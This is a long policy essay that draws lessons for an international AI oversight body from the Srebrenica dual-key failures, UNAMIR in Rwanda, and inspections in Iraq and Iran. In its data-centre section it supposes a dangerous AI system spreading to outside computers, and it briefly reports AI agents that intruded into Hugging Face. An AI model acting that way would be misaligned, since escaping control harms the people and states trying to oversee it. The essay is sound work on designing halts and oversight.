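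The system failed its first test in March 1994, when a Serb tank was firing near French UN troops at Bihać, another safe area, and the approvals took so long that NATO's aircraft never attacked. A month later, NATO carried out air strikes on Serb forces attacking Goražde, and the bombardment of the town stopped for a while after each one. The Serbs then took about 150 UN personnel hostage. After a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft on 16 April, NATO's officers complained that the UN had made the pilot pass over the target several times to confirm that a tank was really attacking. NATO's southern commander then said he would no longer approve attacks on such targets, only on strategic ones. Within about five weeks, the UN and NATO had each prevented or limited attacks under the dual-key system.

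In May 1995 NATO bombed ammunition bunkers, and the Serbs responded by seizing several hundred UN personnel, some of whom they chained to likely targets. The Secretary-General's special representative, Yasushi Akashi, then told UN commanders that the safety of UN staff was, for now, more important than carrying out the mandate. The last hostages came home on 18 June, less than three weeks before the attack on Srebrenica.

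### Srebrenica, July 1995

A Dutch battalion with about 150 fighting soldiers guarded Srebrenica when some 2,000 Serb troops attacked with tanks and artillery. The battalion's commander had to send requests for air support to a UN headquarters in Tuzla, which passed them to Sarajevo, which passed them to Zagreb. There the Force Commander, General Bernard Janvier, advised Akashi, who decided for the UN whether to approve close air support.

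| Date | Request | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 July | The battalion asks for close air support as the Serbs attack its observation posts | Staff in Sarajevo turn the requests down and prefer to withdraw the soldiers |
| 9 July | Sarajevo sends Zagreb a written request with a list of targets | Janvier and Akashi keep it in reserve and warn the Serbs not to attack a new Dutch blocking position |
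| 10 July, evening | The battalion asks again as Serb infantry appear above the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approve; Janvier decides to wait for daylight |
| 11 July, morning | The battalion asks at about 07:45 and then again | A request reaches Sarajevo at about 10:00 and Zagreb about an hour later; Akashi approves it at 12:17 |
| 11 July, 14:40 | – | Two aircraft drop two bombs, after Serb troops have entered the town |

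The refusals in Sarajevo also left Akashi, Janvier and UN headquarters in New York uninformed. On 8 July the UN's senior commanders for Bosnia met the Secretary-General in Geneva, and nobody mentioned the attack. Two days later his representative briefed the Security Council without knowing that the Dutch had asked for aircraft. He also told the Council, wrongly, that Bosnian government troops had fired on a UN vehicle. The headquarters in Sarajevo filtered both the requests and the news it passed up, so its superiors could not tell that it was refusing requests.

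On the morning of 11 July the Dutch soldiers were in their bunkers because they expected massive air strikes at 06:50. Their superiors had not ordered any and were waiting for the battalion to report a new attack and request close air support. One of that morning's requests may have been delayed by half an hour because it was on the wrong form, because it was incomplete or because the fax line was down. The United Nations could not establish which. NATO's aircraft had been in the air since 06:00 and had to return to Italy to refuel.

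The UN chain of command turned down at least three requests for air support, and possibly five, before Srebrenica fell. Serb forces then murdered thousands of men and boys. In November 1999, 7,336 people from Srebrenica were still missing.

Participants at a 2015 conference agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). That is fair for the war as a whole, but NATO refused no requests in the week before Srebrenica fell. The obstacle was UN approval, because four headquarters stood between the soldiers under fire and the man who could give it, and most of the people in that chain did not want to use aircraft.

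The early refusals to bomb probably did more damage than the confusion on the morning of 11 July. Serb documents and officials suggest that the attackers at first wanted only the southern part of the enclave, and decided to take the town when they saw that the UN would not or could not stop them. Nobody can be sure that bombing on 8 July would have changed their minds, but by noon on 11 July it was too late to deter much.

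The Dutch government's part shows how a government can intervene without breaking a rule, even after handing over operational control of its battalion. On the evening of 10 July, Janvier had his chief of staff ask the Dutch defence minister what his government wanted. The government replied that it would accept Janvier's decision, even if the Serbs took revenge on Dutch hostages. After the bombing the next afternoon, the Serbs threatened to kill the hostages and shell the refugees. The minister telephoned Akashi and asked him to stop the attacks because Serb troops were too close to the Dutch. Akashi felt he had no choice, and the attacks ended.

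### The key passes to the generals

Ministers from 15 countries met in London on 21 July and warned that an attack on Goražde would bring a "substantial and decisive response". NATO's council turned this warning into orders on 25 July and extended them to the other remaining safe areas on 1 August. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, gave the UN key to Janvier with immediate effect. Both keys were still required, but military commanders now held them and could turn them without asking a civilian.

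On 28 August, shortly after 11:00, a Serb mortar round killed 37 people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away on personal business, so the key passed to the UNPROFOR commander in Sarajevo, General Rupert Smith. Smith decided to ask for air strikes but first waited for a group of UN soldiers to leave Serb-held territory, where they could easily have been taken hostage. He pretended not to know who had fired so that the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, would not become suspicious. Smith turned his key at about 20:00 without consulting his UN superiors or any contributing state. Officials in New York learned of it six hours later. The bombing began at 03:00 on 30 August, once the weather and technical preparations allowed.

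NATO's campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, ended the siege of Sarajevo and helped bring about a peace agreement that autumn. It is hard to tell how much the new arrangement contributed, because governments had become far more willing to use force after Srebrenica, the UN had moved many exposed soldiers, and a Croatian offensive was defeating the Serbs on the ground. But under the old chain of command, Smith would have needed the agreement of officials who had serious doubts, as their messages over the following days show.

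Annan recalls that one of those doubts was whether UN officials could stop the bombing once they had turned their key. Smith and his NATO counterpart had agreed that the attacks would continue until both judged that the threat to Sarajevo had passed, so the UN alone could not end them. Akashi wrote to the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations". The aims also grew. A UN spokesman announced that the purpose was to cripple the Serb "war machine", and UN headquarters replied that the Security Council had given no such mandate and never would. Delegation made the decision faster but weakened control over what followed.

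### National caveats, and the case for them

A national caveat is a limit that a contributing state sets on what a commander may order its people to do. The state may put it in writing when the troops arrive, or the commander may discover it only when he gives an order. In September 1993, the UN Force Commander ordered part of a Nordic battalion to replace the Canadians in Srebrenica. The battalion's commander refused on instructions from the Swedish government. The Canadians had to stay until the Dutch took over in January 1994.

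NATO met the same problem in Kosovo, where it has led a peacekeeping force since 1999. In March 2004, ethnic Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across the province for two days. Some contingents could not leave their own sectors or take part in riot control, so the NATO commander could not freely send troops where he needed them. German law did not allow German soldiers to use tear gas, so those in Prizren had few options between standing aside and shooting. Rioters burned down the town's Serb quarter and several old churches. Nineteen people died across Kosovo, and thousands fled their homes. Germany changed its tear gas law later that year.

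The best argument for caveats is that without them there may be no troops at all. Governments have to answer to their own parliaments and voters when soldiers die, and few would let a foreign general use their troops however he liked. A caveat known in advance does limited harm because the commander can plan around it and assign the task to others. Sweden's refusal and the Italian negotiations in Mogadishu did more harm because the commanders learned of them only after giving the order.

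A second key has a different justification, which is that it was reasonable to give a say to the organisation whose staff would suffer the retaliation. The UN had thousands of lightly armed people within reach of Serb guns, while NATO's pilots returned to bases in Italy. The hostage-taking of May 1995 confirmed the danger to UN staff. Smith used his key well in August partly because he knew where his soldiers were and waited until they were safe. In July, the people who held the key were far from Srebrenica and had become so worried about retaliation that they gave too little weight to the danger there.

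### A halt at data centres in two rival states

Applying the UN investigators' findings to AI is inference, since they were not writing about it. Suppose copies of a dangerous system are running in an American and a Chinese data centre and breaking into outside computers. A shared oversight body has staff at both sites, on loan from their governments, and about four hours to stop the system.

Even the improved arrangement of August 1995 would be much too slow for a halt order, since 40 hours passed between the mortar attack and the first bombs. In July 2026 OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to start stopping its own tests, even though it had no foreign government to consult. A halt order that has to pass through four offices would arrive too late. The body would need one duty officer who can issue the order at any hour, and each state would need one official with the legal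 power to make the host carry it out.

Separate reporting lines would be the next obstacle. An American on loan to the shared body might receive the halt order and then a call from Washington telling him to wait. Based on the UN's experience, he would probably wait, because the US government controls his career and the body can at most send him home. A rule against national instructions won't change this. It would be safer to send the order directly to the official whom national law requires to act. That official could also hold a post in the shared body, as Montgomery did in the UN force, but this saves time only if his national post lets him act without first asking a distant headquarters.

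The people involved should also practise together beforehand. In Mogadishu the armoured vehicles were in the same city as the trapped soldiers, but the convoy still took hours to assemble. The host's engineers, the national official and the body's staff could rehearse a shutdown every few months, using only one section of a data centre if a full shutdown would cost too much.

Caveats, the limits states place on their cooperation, would do more harm in AI enforcement than in peacekeeping. When Sweden refused to send troops to Srebrenica, Canadian troops could stay there. But if China barred everyone from touching a data centre its army uses, or the United States admitted only people with a security clearance, other states' engineers could not step in. States will insist on some limits, so a treaty should require them to declare each one in advance and name who will carry out the halt instead.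 If a state first raises a limit during an emergency, that should count as a refusal.

Foreign staff at these sites would also be vulnerable, much as UN soldiers in Serb territory were. A government that resented a halt order could detain them, and their home state might then press the body to withdraw the order. Staff who only observe and report would be less useful as hostages than staff needed to carry out the halt, and remote monitoring would require fewer staff of either kind.

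The dual key is the arrangement least suited to AI enforcement. In Bosnia, the two organisations that held the keys were deciding about a third party. Between the United States and China, the state whose agreement is needed would often be the one whose own developer has to stop. Requiring both to agree would therefore give each a veto over halts on its own territory. The alternative is to let either state stop the system. The figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that the two states decide independently.

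| Situation | Chance of a halt if both must agree | Chance of a halt if either can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger; each state is 90% likely to want a halt in time | 81% | 99% |
| Real danger; one state is 90% likely, the state whose developer must stop only 30% | 27% | 93% |
| False alarm; each state is 5% likely to believe it | 0.25% | 9.75% |

The better rule depends on how much harm each mistake could do. Nobody can undo a bombing, which is a good reason to require two signatures. A training run can usually restart from its last saved copy, so a mistaken halt of a few hours wastes money and time, while a missed halt might let a system spread to machines that nobody controls. That favours letting either state stop a training run or an internal test. The case is weaker for a public service that hospitals or power companies rely on, since a sudden shutdown could hurt people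 too. For such services, it may be better to let either state cut the system's access to outside computers but require both to agree to a full shutdown.

Either government could also abuse a right to stop its rival's systems, by delaying a competitor before an important release or by claiming to see dangers every month. One defence is to make every halt apply to comparable systems in both countries, so that a state cannot stop its rival's systems without stopping its own. This would work best while the two are roughly level. A state that is far behind loses less from a joint halt and might call one to catch up, so the treaty would also need to limit how often each state may call a halt.

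The halt would also need a time limit. In Bosnia, both commanders had to agree that the bombing had achieved its purpose, so the UN could not end on its own a campaign it had helped start. If both states had to agree before a system could restart, either could make a precautionary halt permanent. The halt could instead lapse after 72 hours unless the shared body's technical staff found evidence of danger or both states extended it. Three days is a guess, though OpenAI and Hugging Face took only one day to trace the July attack once they compared evidence.

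Neither state could enforce such a halt on the other's territory by order alone. The two could instead arrange for large clusters of chips to run only while both keep renewing their permission, perhaps every few hours. Either could then cause a halt by not renewing, and nobody would have to enter a building or persuade a reluctant official. But each government would be giving its rival the power to turn off its most valuable computers in a crisis, and a hacker who got into the system could do the same. They might accept this for a few very large training sites that do no other work, but they are very unlikely to accept it for computers that their armies or banks depend on.

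## The failure to reinforce the UN force in Rwanda

On 17 May 1994, six weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council authorised a force of 5,500 troops to help protect civilians. Ten weeks later, the genocide was over and the force had 550 troops in the country. The UN owned little of what the force needed, so it had to ask some states for soldiers and others for armoured vehicles to carry them, at a time when members owed it more than $1 billion for peacekeeping. A shared oversight body for AI could have the same problem if its founders agreed on its powers but left staff, equipment and money for later.

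### The force its commander wanted and the force he got

In August 1993 Rwanda's government and the Rwandese Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi refugees, signed a peace agreement and wanted a neutral force to supervise it. The Canadian general Roméo Dallaire led the UN's survey team and later commanded the force. His team estimated that the force would need 4,500 troops.

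UN officials cut Dallaire's troop estimate before the Security Council saw it, because they didn't expect the Council to approve so many. They were probably right, since the United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100 people and France thought 1,000 would be enough. The Secretary-General asked for 2,548. In October the Council approved a mission, UNAMIR, but dropped the proposal that it help recover weapons. This account comes from the independent inquiry that the United Nations (1999) commissioned under Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister. Dallaire told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered his estimate had he known of a UN human rights report, published weeks earlier, that raised the possibility that massacres of Tutsi already amounted to genocide.

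UNAMIR never got the equipment it needed for even the smaller job. It asked for 22 armoured personnel carriers and received eight, of which five were roadworthy. Human Rights Watch found that often only one or two were running. The Bangladeshi contingent arrived without the most basic supplies. The Council kept asking for savings as late as 5 April 1994, the day before the genocide began. On 8 April, most units had drinking water for one or two days, food for two days at most and fuel for two or three. They were shortest of ammunition and small arms.

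### The January warning

On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant, a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the militia of the president's party. The informant said he had orders to register all Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also said the militia planned to kill some Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in the force. He offered to lead the UN to a store of at least 135 weapons if it protected his family.

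Dallaire said he would act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only on protecting the informant. Headquarters told him to do nothing yet and later ruled that a raid would exceed the mandate. It instructed him to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and to brief the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States. The president promised to investigate but never reported back. The head of his party reportedly responded by speeding up the distribution of weapons.

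The officials in New York had reasons for their caution. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the United States and other permanent members of the Council pressed them daily to avoid another disaster like the battle in Mogadishu three months earlier. The inquiry faults the officials for never telling the Council that the mandate was too weak for the danger, but not for how they read the mandate, since the Council had deliberately weakened the clause on weapons. The criticism seems fair because, although the Council might well have refused to change anything, it would have known about the warning when it decided.

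The UN also tried to pressure the government by repeatedly threatening to withdraw the force unless the parties carried out the peace agreement. The extremists wanted the force to leave, so the threat may have encouraged them to obstruct the agreement.

### From 2,500 troops to 270

On the evening of 6 April, attackers shot down the president's plane as it came in to land at Kigali. Soldiers and militiamen began killing opposition politicians and Tutsi within hours. The next day they murdered the prime minister and ten Belgian soldiers whom the UN had sent to guard her. Belgium announced on 12 April that it would withdraw its troops, as the militia had hoped, and then lobbied the Council to withdraw the rest of the force.

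The figures below combine the inquiry's with those in UN Peacekeeping's history of the mission.

| Date in 1994 | Authorised strength | Strength in Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | 2,548 | 2,165 troops and 321 observers |
| 20 April, after the Belgians left | 2,548 | 1,515 troops and 190 observers |
| Early May | About 270, from 21 April | 444 |
| 19 June | 5,500, from 17 May | 503 |
| 25 July | 5,500 | 550 |
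| October | 5,500 | 5,500 |

About 800,000 people died in roughly 100 days. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked the Council on 29 April to reconsider its cut to the force, and the Council took 18 days to agree on a larger one.

Tripodi (2025) argues in *Rwanda 1994* that the original force could have stopped the genocide despite its size and poor equipment, but that its senior leaders lacked the determination and competence to use it. Dallaire said his mission was not "equipped, trained or staffed" for such operations. The inquiry concluded that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, but that these troops were short of everything and were not working as one force. Within days, the Bangladeshi troops had stopped responding to orders, and the Belgian troops were in practice taking orders from Belgium's own evacuation force.

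Tripodi's argument is strongest for the first days, when the killers were still organising and France, Belgium and Italy flew in their own soldiers to evacuate foreigners. It doesn't explain why the UN's reinforcements still hadn't arrived in late June. The Council had decided in May to act, but the UN couldn't find the troops.

### Waiting for vehicles

The UN planned to deploy all 5,500 troops within a month, with the first battalion securing Kigali's airport and other sites within a week. Ghana was ready to send soldiers immediately, but they had no armoured carriers and had to wait for other governments to supply some. Two weeks after the Council's decision, the Secretary-General reported that the first phase alone would take another four to six weeks. A few other African governments were willing to send troops if somebody else paid for and equipped them, but most UN members offered nothing.

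The UN had a standby list where governments recorded troops and equipment they might lend. Laegreid considers it an improvement because officials could see what was potentially available, but listing troops didn't oblige a government to send them. Boutros-Ghali later wrote that 19 governments had troops on standby when the Council expanded the mission, and that none agreed to contribute.

France moved much faster. It offered on 20 June to lead its own operation, the Council approved it on 22 June, and Operation Turquoise began the next day. This made thousands of soldiers available after UN officials had spent more than a month looking for troops. By early July the French were setting up a protected zone covering about a fifth of Rwanda. France could move quickly because it commanded its own troops and shared the expense of the operation only with its partners.

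Operation Turquoise deployed quickly, but France decided where it went and what it did there. Five of the Council's 15 members abstained, and the RPF strongly opposed the operation. Dallaire had to replace 42 peacekeepers from Congo, Senegal and Togo because the RPF objected to those countries' part in the French force. Many people the inquiry interviewed thought Turquoise saved lives, though opinions differ on how effective it was. A body without its own forces may get help quickly from a powerful state, but only if that state wants to help, and largely on that state's terms.

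### Deadlines and standby lists after Rwanda

In 2000 a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi proposed deadlines for deploying peacekeeping missions. According to a United Nations summary of its report, a traditional mission, which monitors a ceasefire between states, should fully deploy within 30 days, and a more complex one after a civil war within 90. The panel wanted member states to prepare joint brigades that could meet these deadlines. According to GSDRC's summary, it also wanted simpler purchasing rules, more authority for missions to buy what they need, and a global logistics strategy. The panel also said officials should tell the Security Council "what it needs to know, not what it wants to hear", which reads like a comment on the way officials had reduced Dallaire's figure of 4,500 troops.

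The UN did build up a stock of vehicles and equipment at its base in Brindisi, Italy. It had less success with troops. Denmark and other states had set up a standby brigade in 1996, but each member still decided case by case whether to take part. The brigade sent troops to the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000, mostly supplied planners and headquarters staff after that, and closed in 2009. The Council authorised almost 20,000 soldiers for Darfur in July 2007, but only about 12,000 were in place at the end of 2008. Since 2015 the UN has run a newer register, the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System. Officials inspect the units that states offer, and states with units at the highest level of readiness pledge to deploy them within 60 days of a request. Inspections should prevent another contingent from arriving without supplies, as the Bangladeshi one did. But governments can still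 refuse to send troops, and the register does much less to solve that problem.

### The cash shortage of 2025 and 2026

The UN now can't even pay for the peacekeepers it already has. Members must pay fixed shares of the peacekeeping budget, about 26% for the United States and about 24% for China. By autumn 2025 the US was more than $2.8 billion in arrears, and the UN announced that it would send home around a quarter of its troops and police, or 13,000 to 14,000 people, according to TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall*.

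*Global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026), published in The National, reports that the UN had started that budget year $2 billion short, more than a third of what it had expected to raise. Late payment by China or other members adds to such gaps, but the American share is the largest. In July 2026 the General Assembly approved a smaller peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) argues that a smaller budget can't solve what it calls a $4.2 billion payment problem. A budget only authorises spending, and the UN still needs members to send the money.

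Adebajo's *The crisis in global peacekeeping* (2026) counts 44,896 UN peacekeepers in March 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose count also includes missions run by other organisations, reported 78,633 peacekeepers at the end of 2025. That was 17% fewer than a year earlier and the lowest number in at least 25 years, according to Defense News' *Peacekeeping troop numbers fall to lowest in at least 25 years* (2026). The institute's researchers doubt that regional organisations can fill the gap, because those organisations are also short of money and often can't agree.

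### Whether the UN should enforce anything

The disagreement over using force predates the cash shortage. In 1994, the UN's commission on Somalia concluded that the UN should refrain from further enforcement inside states. Its report came out just as the UN was looking for troops for Rwanda. Five years later, the Rwanda inquiry concluded nearly the opposite, that nobody can be neutral in the face of genocide and that the UN must be ready to protect people who expect its protection because its troops are there.

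Secretary-General António Guterres leans towards the older view. "We cannot keep peace where there is no peace to keep," he told the Security Council in September, as quoted in WAM's *Guterres calls for a comprehensive reset of UN peace operations* (2026). He wants peacekeeping to support political settlements, never replace them. Adebajo observes that UN troops often refuse dangerous enforcement tasks, while African regional forces have been readier to fight but rarely get the money and transport to do it. Guterres' review of peace operations makes 47 recommendations, but the Institute for Security Studies' *UN Peace Operations Review May Struggle to Deliver for Africa* (2026) warns that a new Secretary-General takes office in January and may have other priorities.

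Guterres' position is sensible for an organisation that can't pay its present troops. Promising protection without the means to provide it is dangerous. In April 1994 about 2,000 people took refuge at a school in Kigali because Belgian UN soldiers were there. When the soldiers left, the militia waiting outside killed many of the people who had sheltered there.

### What an AI oversight body would need ready

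The list below is inferred from what UNAMIR lacked and from the AI cases of 2026.

| Resource | What the body should hold in advance | What it could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | A permanent core team, with security clearance from each state where it may have to work | Specialists from national institutes for longer investigations, if they already have clearance |
| Testing tools | Its own tests, and a capable model that it can run itself | Developers' test results, as a cross-check |
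| Secure computing | Sealed machines for confidential records and for testing a model | Rented chips for work that involves no secrets |
| Access agreements | Signed terms with home states, developers and hosts, including visas and export licences | Nothing, because negotiation during an emergency would take too long |
| Translators | A few people who know the technical vocabulary in English and Chinese | More people for written records after the first days |
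| Money | At least a year's costs, paid in before the body starts work | Extra contributions for a long operation |

People also need the right equipment and permits before they can work. Ghana's soldiers were no use in Rwanda without vehicles, and an examiner would be no use at a data centre without an export licence or a machine to run the tests on. The body might therefore count a team as ready only when all its members could start work at a named site the same day.

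States will probably lend the oversight body some of its staff, as they have for weapons inspections. For each loan, the state should sign a commitment to release the person within hours, and the body should have enough permanent staff to begin without them. Otherwise the body would have a standby list like the UN's, and governments would decide during the emergency whether to honour it.

Money should be the easiest item to supply. If, for illustration, an AI oversight body employed 300 staff at $400,000 each per year and spent the same amount again on computing, the total of $240 million would be less than 5% of the UN's peacekeeping budget. Deciding who pays is harder. The United States and China together owe about half of the peacekeeping budget, and they are home to most of the developers that the body would have to examine. If the AI body divided its costs similarly, either state could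 weaken it by paying late. A reserve would give the body time to find other money, and the treaty could cap any one state's share.

Dallaire's cable suggests some preparations that take few resources. The body's rules should state what staff may do without asking headquarters when they receive a credible warning. The rules should also protect informants and let staff secure a developer's records before telling the developer what they have heard, since Habyarimana's party may have handed out weapons sooner because it was warned. If a government obstructs an inspection, the body shouldn't threaten to leave, because the government may want it to.

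In some ways, an AI oversight body would have a far easier job than UNAMIR. The killers in Rwanda were at roadblocks and in villages across the country, so the UN needed thousands of soldiers and a way to supply them. There are few frontier developers and large data centres, and most of their locations are known, so a shared body could permanently station small teams near the main sites instead of flying in a battalion. This advantage would disappear if a state hid a data centre, or if a dangerous model had already spread to thousands of ordinary computers.

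The job would be harder in other ways. The Brahimi report's 30-day deployment target would be far too slow for AI agents like those that spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face. Many countries have trained infantry, but people who can test a frontier model are scarce, and the developers employ many of them. Most governments stayed out of Rwanda because they had little at stake there. The United States and China have a great deal at stake in AI, so they might well provide the people and the money but still refuse to let the oversight body use them against their own developers.

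## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and Iran

The UN inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991 had much of what Dallaire's force in Rwanda lacked, including a strong mandate, specialist equipment and, at first, a united Security Council. They worked there until 1998 and again for almost four months in 2002 and 2003. In Iran, inspectors monitored an unusually detailed nuclear agreement from 2016. Both governments at times refused to let inspectors in. The consequences of a refusal depended mostly on whether the Council's permanent members agreed, and since 1998 they usually have not.

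### The terms Iraq accepted in 1991

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and everything it could use to build a nuclear weapon. It had 15 days to declare what it owned and where it was.

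A new Special Commission, UNSCOM, dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, dealt with the nuclear programme and took custody of any material Iraq could use in a bomb. UNSCOM also chose which undeclared sites either organisation would inspect. The UN Security Council confirmed this power in Resolution 715 that October and extended it to surveillance flights.

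The right to go beyond Iraq's own list was essential. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq declared but missed a large secret effort to build a bomb.

The resolution's main penalty, a UN ban on Iraq's exports, including oil, was already in force and would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. The United States or Britain could therefore keep the ban in place with a veto. The ban put heavy pressure on Iraq, but Iraq had reason to doubt that complying would end it, especially after the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said in 1997 that disarmament alone would not be enough to lift the sanctions.

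### Four days in a Baghdad car park

Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when an IAEA team photographed trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. The best-known standoff followed in September.

On 23 September a team of 44 under David Kay, an American working for the IAEA, searched a building in Baghdad and found records of the nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials took the papers away and returned only some of them. The next morning the team entered a second building, copied and collected more documents, and refused to hand them over. The Iraqis then would not let the team leave with the documents.

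The inspectors spent four days in the car park, living in their vehicles. They used a satellite telephone to report to their superiors and give interviews to journalists around the world. Iraq accused Kay of working for American intelligence. The Security Council threatened to enforce its resolutions, and on 28 September Iraq let the team go with the documents once both sides had made a list of them. The documents included a progress report on designing a nuclear weapon, work that Iraq had denied doing.

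Kay's team could not force its way out. It succeeded because the Council was united, coalition aircraft were still close by and Iraq had lost a war seven months earlier. The telephone also helped, because it meant Iraq could not detain the inspectors quietly.

### What the inspectors found and what they missed

By the late 1990s, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 48 long-range missiles. It had accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. The IAEA had removed the highly enriched uranium and demolished the main weapons-design site. In 1997 it reported finding no sign that Iraq could still produce a meaningful amount of bomb material.

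The biological programme took much longer to uncover. Iraq denied for four years that it had produced biological weapons agents. UNSCOM became suspicious because Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted production in July 1995. The following month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and handed over a huge collection of documents. Inspectors had been visiting the main biological plant, Al Hakam, for years while Iraq claimed it made animal feed. UNSCOM had the plant blown up in 1996.

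After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country. It found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its remaining chemical weapons the same year and abandoned biological weapons by 1996, but that Saddam hoped to start again once sanctions ended.

Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors present and had kept poor records, so it couldn't prove its account when it later told the truth. UNSCOM treated the gaps in the records as signs of possible hidden weapons, which was reasonable after Iraq's many lies but turned out to be wrong.

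### Borrowed inspectors and borrowed intelligence

UNSCOM had few employees of its own and borrowed most of its experts from governments, which kept paying them. This arrangement was quick and cheap, and few people outside governments knew how to take apart a chemical warhead. UNSCOM also needed governments' intelligence, because Iraqi security units moved files and equipment ahead of inspections. Satellite pictures and tips from defectors were often the only way to find them.

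From 1996 UNSCOM also used radio scanners to listen to the units that were hiding material. Several governments supplied equipment or analysed the recordings. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who ran much of this work, resigned in August 1998. He said the United States had taken over the eavesdropping and passed little of the resulting intelligence back to UNSCOM.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the US had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping operation to collect intelligence for itself. American officials confirmed the cooperation but said its purpose was to help UNSCOM disarm Iraq. According to later press reports, US technicians had also hidden listening equipment in the radio relays for UNSCOM's cameras without telling its leaders. The same intercepted communications could show where Iraq hid weapons and where Saddam slept, so even an honest operation would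 have been hard to separate from spying on his government. The reports seemed to confirm what Iraq had said since Kay's inspection, that the inspectors were spies, and UNSCOM was disbanded after the reports came out.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. UNMOVIC's inspectors signed UN contracts and were paid by the UN out of Iraqi oil revenue, so inspectors no longer depended on their governments for their salaries. Blix accepted intelligence from any government but gave none in return. Critics complained that he was discarding UNSCOM's most experienced people, and some of that experience was hard to replace.

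The one-way rule also let UNMOVIC test what governments claimed to know. Blix later said that his inspectors had visited dozens of sites that intelligence services recommended, found something relevant at only three, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any.

### Inspectors without a united Council

The permanent members began to disagree while UNSCOM was still working. By 1997 Russia, France and China wanted to move towards lifting the sanctions, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep up the pressure. In October 1997 Russia, France and China abstained on a resolution that threatened travel bans for Iraqi officials who blocked inspections. Within days Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave.

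Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise in February 1998 under which diplomats would accompany the inspectors to eight presidential sites, large compounds with many buildings. Iraq stopped new inspections in August and then all cooperation in October. It relented in November, with American bombers already in the air. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq still wasn't fully cooperating. He withdrew his staff, and the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes on 16 December while the Council was meeting to discuss his report.

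The United States and Britain said earlier Security Council resolutions authorized their 1998 strikes on Iraq, but Russia and China disagreed. After the strikes, Iraq refused to let inspectors return for almost four years. Four Council members, including Russia, China and France, abstained on the resolution that created UNMOVIC, so Iraq had little reason to fear that the Council would enforce it.

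In November 2002, with an American invasion force gathering, the UN Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded the permitted range, and it supervised Iraq's destruction of about 70 of them. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

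The resolution threatened "serious consequences" without saying who would decide on them or when. The US and Britain sought a second resolution, could not get enough votes, and invaded on 20 March, two days after the inspectors had left. This time the inspectors had been let in everywhere, and they were largely right. The threat of invasion had done much to secure their access, but the governments making the threat did not wait for the results of the inspections.

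### Iran's 24-day clock

The next large inspection agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had much more precise rules. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement's text forms part of UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015).

IAEA inspectors could enter the sites Iran had declared without having to argue for access. They could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz every day, and electronic seals and instruments sent them data between visits. Iran also agreed to issue long-term visas and to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors.

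Undeclared sites, including any on military bases, had a separate procedure. The table follows one request from the day the IAEA makes it, through a refusal, to the return of sanctions. It assumes that nobody extends a deadline and that the complaining state acts at once.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The IAEA tells Iran what worries it and asks for an explanation; this stage has no deadline |
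| 0 | The IAEA requests access in writing and gives its reasons |
| 0–14 | Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or on another way to settle the concern |
| 15–21 | The deal's eight members consult and, by consensus or by five votes, advise what Iran should do |
| 22–24 | Iran carries out the decision |
| 25–59 | If Iran refuses, a complaint goes through the members' Joint Commission, their foreign ministers or an advisory board, and the Commission again |
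| 60–89 | The Security Council has 30 days to vote |
| End of day 89 | The old UN sanctions return |

The five-vote rule meant that Iran, Russia and China could not block an inspection if the three European states, the EU and the United States all wanted it. They could not have blocked it by boycotting the vote either, because the Joint Commission's rules, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), set no quorum. But after President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, only four Western votes remained, and the Europeans would have needed Russia or China for the fifth.

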